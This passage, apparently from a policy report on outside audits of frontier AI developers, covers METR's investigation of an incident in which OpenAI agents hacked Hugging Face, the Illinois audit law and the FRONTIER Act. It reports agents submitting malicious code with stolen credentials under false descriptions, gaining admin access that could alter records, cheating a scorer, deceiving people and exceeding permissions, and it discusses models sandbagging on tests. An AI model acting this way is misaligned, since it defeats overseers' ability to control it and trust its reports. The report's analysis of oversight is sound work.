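| Principal: who controls the auditor? | The agent or its operators review themselves | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, which has enforceable access | 2 |
| Substrate: what technology do the auditor and the audited system share? | The same model, tools and hosting | No shared AI components, or checks that don't use AI at all | 0 or 1 |
| Evidence: who could have altered the records? | The agent, because the evidence is its own account | Almost nobody, because secure hardware vouches for the records as the agent creates them | 0 or 1 |

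METR gets a 2 on the first scale because it is a separate organization. It can't get a 3 because OpenAI invited it and no law gave it access. The scale doesn't distinguish METR from an auditor that takes OpenAI's money, which is a little unfair to METR.

The substrate score is low because the investigators used AI to read most of the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens (word fragments) long. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the incident. Greenblatt (2026) estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the model accounted for about 5% of the activity. The investigators checked some of its work by hand but had to rely on it for much of the rest.

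This caused at least one problem. According to a footnote in the report, quoted by a LessWrong commenter, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second AI agent review the case, and it suggested that Sol might have made the behavior sound too alarming. They found no specific evidence that either reviewer was misleading them on purpose.

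Adding more reviewers doesn't solve this problem if they all use the same model. Ghanem and Al-Bander adapt a formula from reliability engineering to show why. Let γ be the chance that a fault falls in a blind spot that all the reviewers share, and q the chance that a single reviewer misses a fault outside it. The chance that k reviewers all miss a fault is

γ + (1 − γ) × qᵏ

Suppose all reviewers miss the same 5% of faults (γ), and each independently misses 10% of the rest (q). One reviewer then misses 14.5% of faults and two miss about 6%, but even 100 reviewers miss 5%. Two reviewers with no blind spots in common, each missing 14.5%, would together miss about 2%.

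In practice, reviewers are rarely fully independent of one another. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones. Switching to another company's model would therefore have helped METR, but probably less than it might seem.

All the records came from OpenAI, which said the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign that they weren't. By July 19 the agents had administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the messages until a day later. METR thinks the agents probably didn't alter the messages but can't rule it out. On the evidence scale, grade 1 is for records that the agent can't secretly change, so a strict grader might give a 0.

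The overall grade would therefore be 0 or 1. This shows which changes would help most, though it doesn't mean that METR's findings are wrong. If a regulator had appointed and paid METR, the first score would have risen to 3, but the overall grade would have stayed the same. To get a higher overall grade, METR would also have needed different AI tools, and records that neither OpenAI nor its agents could rewrite.

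The protocol has a separate question on how much of the relevant activity the records cover, and METR did well on it. METR estimated that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board and described what was missing.

One weakness of the protocol is that taking the lowest score assumes a 2 on one scale is worth the same as a 2 on another, which Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge they can't prove. In their example, a company's internal audit team checks a purchasing agent with a second agent from the same model family, and finds and reports 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. That figure is also based on assumptions rather than measurements.

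### What a full audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out a more ambitious standard. It defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check in which the auditor verifies the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep access to non-public information.

The audit would cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended AI behavior, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It would also examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because a sound assessment of one model can give a false impression of the rest of the company.

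Even an excellent evaluation of a product about to go on sale could have missed OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026. OpenAI says a model first gained administrator access to the package store that same day. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal prototype that the company didn't intend to release.

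*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it could catch | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious gaps in safeguards | Anything the company conceals | $300,000–$600,000 |
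| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to the models' internals, computing records, staff interviews | Careless practices, selective reporting of test results | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to every model, process and decision | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

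It recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible, but adds that both might become possible during 2027 with enough investment.

It counts a 2025 review by METR among the first audits at AAL-1. METR (2025) used redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report to examine the company's argument that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. The Frontier Risk Report probably falls between the first two levels. For that report, METR looked at several companies' internal models and how the companies used them, but studied only the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm.

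The cost estimates may be too low for investigations after an incident. METR used about $400,000 of free API credits in six days at OpenAI, and that alone is within the estimated cost range for a complete AAL-1 audit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes several ways to protect auditors' independence:

- **Disclosure.** Auditors would have to reveal their financial relationships with the companies they audit.
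- **Standard terms.** The same basic contract would apply to every audit, so a company couldn't look for an auditor willing to accept weaker terms.
- **Cooling-off periods.** People would have to wait before moving from a developer to an auditor, or from an auditor to a developer.
- **Other ways of paying.** From AAL-3 upwards, the money would have to come from someone other than the audited company. At AAL-2, auditors would need more than one source of revenue.

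Standard terms on dates, data and redactions might help most in the short term. METR and Redwood agreed the scope of their investigation with OpenAI while the company was still dealing with the incident. If standard terms had already existed, OpenAI would have had to justify any departure from them. Cooling-off periods are harder to adopt because so few people can do this work. With a one-year wait, an audit firm would lose a year of a new expert's work, and most of what the expert knows about frontier models might be out of date by the end of it.

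Auditors would also be expected to assume the worst if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors sometimes do. Some Digital Services Act auditors responded much more weakly, giving no conclusion when they thought they lacked evidence.

### How rarely published audits name an auditor or a standard

These proposals have little existing practice to build on. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and found 58 about how an AI system works with other components, other systems or the people around it. More than half of the 58 don't specify who the auditor is. Nearly 75% use an internal approach, mainly because insiders have the necessary access. At most two documents (fewer than 5%) refer to an established standard or certification.

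Davis and colleagues conclude that in many of these audits, the auditor is effectively the party being audited. Nearly two-thirds of the documents describe joint audits that divide the work among several roles, often including the system's developers. Developers know the system best, but dividing the work this way can leave nobody clearly responsible for the audit's conclusion.

The review describes the state of research rather than current company behavior. Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases in November 2024, before most of METR's work described above. Almost two-thirds of the documents propose a method without applying it, and fewer than 30% concern general-purpose or generative AI. An academic who suggests a new way to test medical software has little reason to name an accredited auditor. Still, a new audit firm would have found very few established methods to copy.

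### Public or private assessors

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that private organizations should do most audits under government supervision, because governments find it hard to hire and retain enough people who understand frontier models, and to keep up as the models change. Governments would set minimum requirements, supervise or accredit the auditors, and punish negligent ones. This arrangement would also avoid giving any single institution too much power over AI. Many of the paper's co-authors work for organizations that could do such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have some stake in this conclusion.

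The argument about expertise is partly about pay. If a developer offers a researcher $1 million a year and a government agency can offer only $200,000, the agency will mostly get people who care a lot about the mission. But private non-profits have the same problem, though it is milder. The British and American institutes have found problems in unreleased models, so governments can do some of this work, but it is less clear that they could do it for every major model and developer.

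Private assessors aren't always faster. Europe's notified bodies are mostly private, and many take more than a year to certify a medical device. METR began work at OpenAI within hours of reaching an agreement, but an official investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have needed an agreement. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The commenter thought the law should require such investigations if companies don't agree to them.

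Both private and public assessors can end up serving the companies they check. Private assessors depend on developers for fees or access, while public agencies can come under political pressure or defer to companies that know more than they do. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about too much self-certification and deference.

The choice is easier if one body appoints the assessor and another does the assessment. A public body could choose and pay private experts, which would give them the top score on Ghanem and Al-Bander's first scale without requiring the government to employ them all. Several US bills would go only part of the way, by having governments license private assessors. The case for a public investigator is strongest after serious incidents, when a company has the most to hide and an assessor that depends on its goodwill is in the weakest position.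 They should also be rarer than new models, so investigating them would take fewer staff than assessing every model.

### How outside testing may change what developers do

#### Limiting the scope

Developers have limited what outsiders can examine. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood is the best-documented case. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look at only one week of events. Strictly, the agreed period began on June 26, but almost all the transcripts they reviewed were from July 7 or later. In an older example, Davis and colleagues describe an outside audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics that covered a single product because the auditors couldn't get access to the others.

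OpenAI's motives are harder to establish. The company said it chose July 13 as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was that day, and METR found evidence consistent with this. Some commenters suspected that OpenAI was protecting research secrets or its reputation. Developers have legitimate reasons for caution, since assessors can be hacked too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information.

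#### Using an assessor's name

Developers also use assessors' names to support their own accounts. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had worked with METR and Redwood on a "third-party assessment" of the models' behavior, which informed its own analysis. This was accurate, but the report also covers why OpenAI's safeguards failed and how it plans to prevent another incident, and a reader could easily assume that METR had checked those parts too. Greenblatt says that the investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming its claims was outside their scope.

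Records show that OpenAI used assessors' names, but not whether doing so misled anyone. Standard terms could reduce the risk of misleading people by requiring a company that names an assessor to state in the same place what the assessor didn't examine.

#### Tuning to known tests

There is less evidence that developers deliberately tune their models to outside assessors' tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data, as a known problem with published tests. Suppose a model can answer half of 100 published questions, and its developer then trains it on 60 of them. If it now answers those 60 correctly and still answers half of the other 40, its score rises from 50 to 80 even if it has learned nothing else. Contamination can happen by accident if a developer collects training data from the internet.

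A developer would want a low score in tests for dangerous abilities. It could train the model to refuse the questions an assessor always asks, which would lower the score without removing the ability. The model could also underperform on purpose without the developer training it to. METR looked for signs of this in GPT-5's reasoning and judged that the model probably wasn't doing it.

Models' attempts to cheat on tests are much better documented. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of an attempt to fool a scorer. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. If training rewards high scores, a model may learn to get them in whatever way works, even if the developer didn't intend it.

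Assessors can make it harder for developers to tune their systems to the tests by keeping the tests secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends secure test environments where the developer can't watch. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out software for this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. However, outsiders can't judge whether a secret test is any good. An assessor could replace its tests each year and publish the old ones, so others could check its work once the tests were no longer useful for cheating.

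## Illinois: the first US law requiring audits of frontier AI developers

METR and other outside assessors have mostly worked at frontier AI companies by invitation. Starting January 1, 2028, Illinois will require the largest of these companies to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), on July 6, 2026. No other US state requires such audits.

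The auditor will mainly check whether a developer follows a safety framework it wrote itself, so a company that promises little can pass more easily. Illinois has also not assigned anyone to supervise the auditors.

### Who must have an audit, and what it covers

The law requires audits of any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A company that later crosses these thresholds has 90 days before the requirement applies to it.

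Each of these developers must publish and follow a safety framework for "catastrophic risk", which the Act limits to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. This definition would not cover a hiring tool that unfairly rejects 100,000 women.

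Under the statute's wording, the auditor checks compliance only with Section 10, which requires the developer to follow its framework, publish a transparency report on each new model, send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report safety incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them. Some law firms, including Cooley (2026), describe the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the whole Act.

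The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. This puts auditors in a stronger position than METR had at OpenAI, which chose the transcripts METR saw. But the developer can make auditors work on its premises and restrict what they copy or write down. The Act grants access only to "materials", with no express right to interview staff or run tests on a model, so a developer could refuse both.

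The developer chooses and pays the auditor, subject to two main rules on independence. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The Act doesn't define a financial interest. The ban would presumably stop an audit firm from owning shares in its client, but it is less clear whether it covers an employee of the firm who owns $500,000 of them. The auditor's report must list any conflicts of interest among the staff involved, which suggests that some conflicts are allowed if the auditor discloses them.

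The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the auditor's methods. The lead auditor must sign it, and the developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so some of the first reports might not appear until 2029.

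The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, $3 million is less than 0.6% of annual revenue, so bad publicity will probably worry developers more than the penalties do.

### Supporters and opponents of the audit clause

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). Both companies had already let METR assess them, so the audits may change less for them than for a developer that has not allowed outside assessments.

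Technology trade groups opposed the audit clause. NetChoice asked the governor to veto the bill or at least strike the clause, arguing that nobody has developed standards for these audits or a way to certify the auditors (Bos 2026, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). CCIA wanted Illinois to copy Virginia, which ordered a study of whether independent verification is feasible (*SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)*, 2026). The head of Chamber of Progress, a group whose partners include Google, objected to "untested auditors" seeing sensitive systems (WIRED, *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*).

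The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, but the opponents are right that frontier AI has no equivalent. Qualified auditors will also be scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that accounting firms may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

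But NetChoice goes too far in calling compliance impossible, because an auditor can check whether a developer ran a promised test even without an agreed measure of safety. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) similarly describes the audit as relatively modest, and adds that the 2028 start gives auditors time to prepare. It also predicts that the law will speed up the development of standards, which seems likely once developers have to buy audits.

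Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028 to find problems early. This is sensible advice, and it would give new auditors some practice. But the Act does not require developers to publish audits they commission before the duty begins, so a developer could privately try several firms and hire the most lenient one for the official audit.

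New York considered a similar clause before Illinois did. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the state's frontier AI bill originally required yearly audit reports to the attorney general. An amendment removed this requirement, apparently before the governor negotiated her own changes. The NYU center attributes the loss of the clause to negotiations with "heavy industry influence". This is plausible, since CCIA had argued that audits would add costs "without increasing safety", but neither MultiState nor the NYU center documents why lawmakers removed the clause. Dougherty writes that New York kept a one-time audit, but Latham & Watkins and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) both find no audit requirement in the final law.

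The federal government could still challenge the Illinois clause. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) thinks the clause makes the state's law more vulnerable to such a challenge than California's or New York's.

### The incentive to promise less

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each release ten models in a year. Alder's framework promises outside testing before every release, while Birch's promises it "where appropriate". Alder has nine models tested and releases the tenth untested because the testers are running late. Birch has two tested.

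Alder failed to follow its own framework, which is a violation, so its auditor may have to report a material deviation and the attorney general could seek a penalty. Birch tested far less, but its auditor would have difficulty identifying a release where Birch didn't follow its framework.

Alder's position is worse than one missed test might suggest. If each promised test has a 10% chance of falling through, independently of the others, the chance that Alder misses at least one in a year is

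1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Birch has almost no chance of a clear violation. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, so a cautious lawyer would tell Alder to copy Birch's wording. Alder might still test every model, but the auditor would no longer hold it to that.

*Solving The RAISE Act Like a (fictional) New York Detective*, a forum post about New York's law, also argues that penalizing developers for breaking their own frameworks rewards them for writing frameworks that are easy to follow. Some developers already write such frameworks. The NYU center quotes one that says "we may also solicit external expert input", a line no auditor could find the company had broken. Scott Wisor of the group Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois bill, told Dougherty that a developer could do everything in its framework and still release something risky.

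An earlier bill from the same House sponsor, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), had the same weakness, since it would also have audited developers against their own documents. Platforms that set their own benchmarks under the Digital Services Act have a similar incentive, but Illinois directly penalizes developers for breaking their promises.

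There are several replies to this argument, and some of them have force.

#### Minimum contents

A developer's framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets risk thresholds, protects unreleased models from theft and uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If Birch's framework did not cover outside testing, it would violate the Act.

However, the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. A strict auditor might decide that "where appropriate" describes nothing unless Birch also states who decides what is appropriate and on what grounds, while a lenient auditor would accept the phrase as it is. The auditor must also assess internal controls, and could point out in that assessment that nobody at Birch is responsible for the decision. But the Act asks for recommendations about complying with Section 10, so the auditor has no duty to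 tell Birch to promise more.

#### Public scrutiny

Anyone can read the frameworks, and a developer that makes a material change has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Alder swapped "every release" for "where appropriate", journalists and rivals would probably notice. Publication protects existing strong promises better than it encourages new ones, because Birch never has to explain why its first version was weak.

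Within the 30 days, Alder could also weaken its framework on Monday, release an untested model on Tuesday and publish the change three weeks later. The Act doesn't specify which version the auditor should apply to Tuesday's release.

The transparency reports may help more. For every new or substantially modified model, a large developer must summarize how far third-party evaluators were involved. A reader could count the models that third parties tested, nine at Alder and two at Birch, whatever the developers promised in their frameworks. Auditors could make this easier by reporting the count next to the promise. This would take almost no extra work, and the Act already allows it.

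#### Liability for weak frameworks

Birch might also fear a lawsuit. The Act creates no private right to sue, but it leaves other legal remedies in place. If one of Birch's untested models contributed to a disaster, victims could try to sue for negligence and cite the vague framework as evidence of carelessness.

It is hard to say how much this would deter Birch, because the threat is remote and Birch benefits from an easy audit every year. Firm promises also carry legal risk, since victims could more easily prove that Alder skipped a test it had promised than that Birch should have promised one. The Act's own penalties do little to discourage weak promises. The attorney general could argue that a very thin framework isn't a "compliant document", or that a company misled the public about how it manages risk. But a framework that covers all ten topics vaguely and honestly would probably survive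 both arguments.

#### Minimum promises

These replies reduce the incentive without removing it. The NYU center wants other states to set substantive standards for what counts as an adequate framework. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, argues that regulation should start with transparency because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

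That is a good argument against fixing technical thresholds in law, but a weaker one against requiring a few basic procedures. A rule requiring someone outside the company to test each major model before release would not go out of date when the tests change. It would also remove Birch's advantage on this point, because both companies would have to make the same promise.

### Who would notice a bad audit

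The Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but lets the developer judge whether they have it. It creates no license, accreditation or inspection for auditors, and its penalties apply only to developers. The trade groups were right about this too. The attorney general could perhaps argue that a developer who hired an incompetent or conflicted firm hadn't obtained the audit the law requires. Even then, the developer would pay the penalty and the auditor could keep working.

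State officials may also struggle to tell a good audit from a bad one, because they normally receive the same kind of redacted report as the public. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) concludes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. Under the statute, even when the attorney general asks for a report, the developer can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the type of redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit.

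The legislature seems to have expected some unredacted reports to reach the state, because under the Act any that officials hold are exempt from public-records requests. The Act also requires developers to keep the full report while a model is in use and for five years afterward. The attorney general might be able to obtain a copy in a lawsuit, but officials would first need a reason to sue, and the best reason could be in the redacted part of the report.

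Suppose an auditor writes that a developer released a model without finishing a promised test of whether it could help someone make a bioweapon. The developer might remove that sentence, arguing that it would tell criminals which model to try. Even if that justifies withholding the sentence from the public, it is a poor reason to withhold it from the attorney general.

The inequality from the Gujarat section suggests that an auditor in Illinois could profit from a false pass. Illinois has banned fees that depend on the result, but a lenient auditor can still hope to be hired again the next year. Officials are unlikely to detect a false pass if they see only redacted reports, and the Act adds nothing to what an auditor would lose if caught. Honest auditing will therefore depend heavily on auditors' concern for their reputations, which wasn't enough in Gujarat.

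Unlike Illinois, New York does not require audits, but it does have a specialized supervisor. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and MultiState adds that the department can write regulations. Illinois has nobody to supervise its auditors. The NYU center suggests that Illinois's emergency management agency, which administers the state's Act, could publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. This would help auditors who are unsure what to do, but it wouldn't catch dishonest ones.

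### What financial auditing changed after Enron

Financial auditing in the United States once had a similar gap. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, in what was then the country's largest bankruptcy. Thomson Reuters' *Former Board Members Speak Out Against Legislative Effort to Eliminate PCAOB* recounts that Enron manipulated its financial statements and that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, allowed it. Andersen also sold Enron consulting services, so a strict audit could have cost it more than the audit fee. The *PCAOB Fact Sheet* (2025) from the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, puts investors' losses from Enron and other frauds involving Andersen at more than $300 billion.

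Accounting firms had largely reviewed each other's work until then. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Illinois has adopted few of its safeguards:

| Safeguard | Auditors of US public companies | Auditors under the Illinois act |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Firms must register with the PCAOB | None |
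| Inspection | Every year for firms with more than 100 public-company clients, at least every three years for others | None |
| Selling other services to the client | The law bans a list of them, including bookkeeping and internal audit | No explicit ban |
| Rotation | Lead partners must hand over after five years | None |
| Who hires the auditor | A committee of independent directors | The developer |
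| Penalties for a bad audit | The PCAOB can fine auditors and bar them from the work | None in the Act |

Companies still pay their auditors under Sarbanes-Oxley, so the reform works mostly by raising the chance of detection and the penalty. Its bans on other services also reduce how much business an auditor can lose by being strict.

Former PCAOB members credit the board with significantly improving audit quality, though they were defending their own agency against an attempt to abolish it. The system doesn't stop every bad auditor. BF Borgers, the accounting firm that copied old working papers, was operating under these rules. Critics of the board don't necessarily want less supervision. According to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board’s Role Still Sparks Debate Two Decades Post-Enron*, board member Christina Ho argued that moving the board's work to the Securities and Exchange Commission,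 a federal agency, could improve audits.

Some of these safeguards would suit Illinois better than others. Partner rotation would achieve little at first, because five years is a long time in AI and there are few people to rotate. Banning auditors from selling other services would address a real conflict of interest, but some of the best firms might give up auditing to keep their consulting work.

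Inspections look more promising. Few companies are likely to meet the Act's thresholds, so a state inspector could review every audit instead of a sample. The Act already makes developers share the cost of administering it. If ten developers split inspection costs of $2 million a year equally, each would pay $200,000. The legislature would have to add inspections to the Act. Starting in 2029, the state must publish a yearly report that can recommend such changes.

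An inspector would need records of how the audit was done, however. Financial auditors keep working papers that show what they examined and how they reached their opinion. In Illinois, a developer can forbid its auditor to copy documents, remove them or even take notes, so two years later an inspector may be unable to tell whether the auditor read 1,000 records or ten. The state could require auditors to keep full working papers in a secure archive on the developer's premises, where an inspector could read them without anything leaving the building. Ideally, this requirement would take effect before the first audits begin in 2028, because missing papers can't be reconstructed later.

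## Licensed private verifiers: the FRONTIER Act, the state bills and their critics

Illinois will require audits of frontier AI developers, but it hasn't assigned anyone to approve or supervise the auditors. Under several other US proposals, a government licenses private bodies, and AI developers hire one of them to check their work. The bills call such a body an independent verification organization (IVO), or "verifier" for short. California's version has failed, Connecticut has enacted a pilot, and the federal FRONTIER Act would make verifiers compulsory for the largest developers.

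The federal bill would give officials much more power over assessors than Illinois does. But developers would still choose their verifiers, and almost nobody could sue a verifier for a careless assessment.

### From regulatory markets to a model bill

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose licensed private regulators for AI in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislatures don't know enough to write detailed rules for AI, and that an industry regulating itself doesn't answer to voters. Under their proposal, the government would set the outcomes it wants and require AI companies to buy regulation from private firms that it licenses. Unlike ordinary certifiers, these firms would develop the methods of regulation as well as apply them.

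For example, a government could adopt the first section's 90% requirement for hiring tools. One private regulator might test tools on invented applications every month, while another might monitor real hiring data. Developers would pick whichever regulator suited them, and the government would withdraw the license of any regulator whose clients kept failing to meet the requirement.

This works if the government can measure the outcome, which is much harder for rare disasters. Suppose the clients of a lax regulator have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the clients of a strict one have a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the lax regulator has a 90% chance of a clean record (0.99¹⁰), compared with 99% for the strict one. So the government would have to judge the two regulators by their methods, which private regulators are supposed to understand better than the government does.

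In 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Ball likens the arrangement to bank supervision, and that a nonprofit called Fathom turned his proposal into model legislation.

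According to Digital Watch's conference summary *Who Watches the Watchers*, Fathom would have verifiers assess outcomes such as child safety and data privacy. A certified developer would get a "rebuttable presumption" in court, meaning the court would assume the developer had met a heightened standard of care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argue for outside checks in Fortune (2026). They say the public has no independent way to tell a frontier company with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one.

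### Three versions of the scheme

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) differs from the two state measures, as AI Frontiers describes them, mainly in making verification compulsory and giving developers nothing in return:

| | California's SB 813 | Connecticut's pilot | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Failed | Enacted in spring 2026 | In committee |
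| Who licenses verifiers | State attorney general | Consumer-protection department, which may approve up to five | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who normally chooses and pays the verifier | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Is joining voluntary? | Yes | Yes | No, for the largest developers |
| Legal protection for the developer | A shield from tort liability | Some help in court, but no complete shield | None |

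A voluntary scheme has to offer developers something, and legal protection is an obvious choice, but it can weaken their incentive to be careful. Suppose a certified developer finds a flaw that its verifier's standard doesn't cover. Fixing it would cost $5 million, and leaving it would cause $40 million of expected harm. A developer that expects to pay for all of that harm will fix the flaw. With a complete liability shield, it has no financial reason to. If it instead has a legal presumption in its favor that cuts its expected payment to $12 million, fixing the flaw is still cheaper.

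This is a reason to prefer Connecticut's partial protection to California's shield. The example assumes that victims could win without the shield, which may be optimistic because it can be hard to prove that a developer's carelessness caused a particular harm. Where victims would rarely win anyway, a shield takes less from them but also gives developers less reason to join.

Protection from lawsuits is worth most to developers that expect to be sued often, so it may attract the riskier ones. A developer that wants only the protection will also look for the least demanding verifier. The FRONTIER Act avoids both problems by making verification compulsory for the largest developers it covers and leaving them open to lawsuits.

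### Where the federal bill stands

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees that day and lists no later action. On November 19, Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of a summary of an updated version, whose full text had not yet been released. The details below are from the July text, so some may change. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

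CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September, the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment. *What They’re Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes supporters including Fathom, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction." Bullock also said that it had flaws and would be difficult to pass.

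Groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed an earlier draft of the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The sponsors then narrowed the ban to state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Capitol Releases, which reposts congressional press releases, reports that the advocacy group Public Knowledge endorsed the bill after opposing the draft. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, objects that the narrower ban has no end date.

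The ban would also block the Illinois audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among the ban's targets. AVERI wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. If the FRONTIER Act became law on March 1, 2027, for example, Illinois could not enforce its audit requirement in January 2028. Developers would have until March 2028 to hire an auditor under the federal law, and probably until late 2028 or later to hire a verifier. The sponsors could close this gap by adding one sentence to delay the ban.

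### A harder question than the one in Illinois

The bill creates two outside checks. The first is a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The auditor does not need a license. The audit requirement applies to frontier model developers that have more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years.

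The second check is the verifier's continuing assessment, which applies only to developers with both more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A company that spent $20 billion of investors' money on a powerful internal model but sold almost nothing would not need a verifier. This is a strange gap in a bill that explicitly covers risks from internal use, and dropping the revenue condition would fix it.

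The verifier would judge whether the framework is adequate, as well as whether the developer follows it. This would prevent a developer from passing by promising very little, which might be possible in Illinois. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks.

But "adequate" here means that the developer has reduced catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. Suppose a verifier estimates a model's benefits at $20 billion and the cost of a possible disaster at $1 trillion. The model passes if the verifier thinks the chance of disaster is 1%, which makes the expected cost $10 billion, but fails if it thinks the chance is 3%, which makes the expected cost $30 billion. Competent experts could easily disagree by that much, so a verifier that wanted to please its client could pass the model without saying anything provably false.

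Americans for Responsible Innovation objects instead that developers would apply this test themselves when deciding whether to release a model. The verifier can report that a model fails the test but can't stop the release.

### What the rules for verifiers reward

No verifier has worked under these rules, so what follows about their effects is inference from the text.

#### Getting a license

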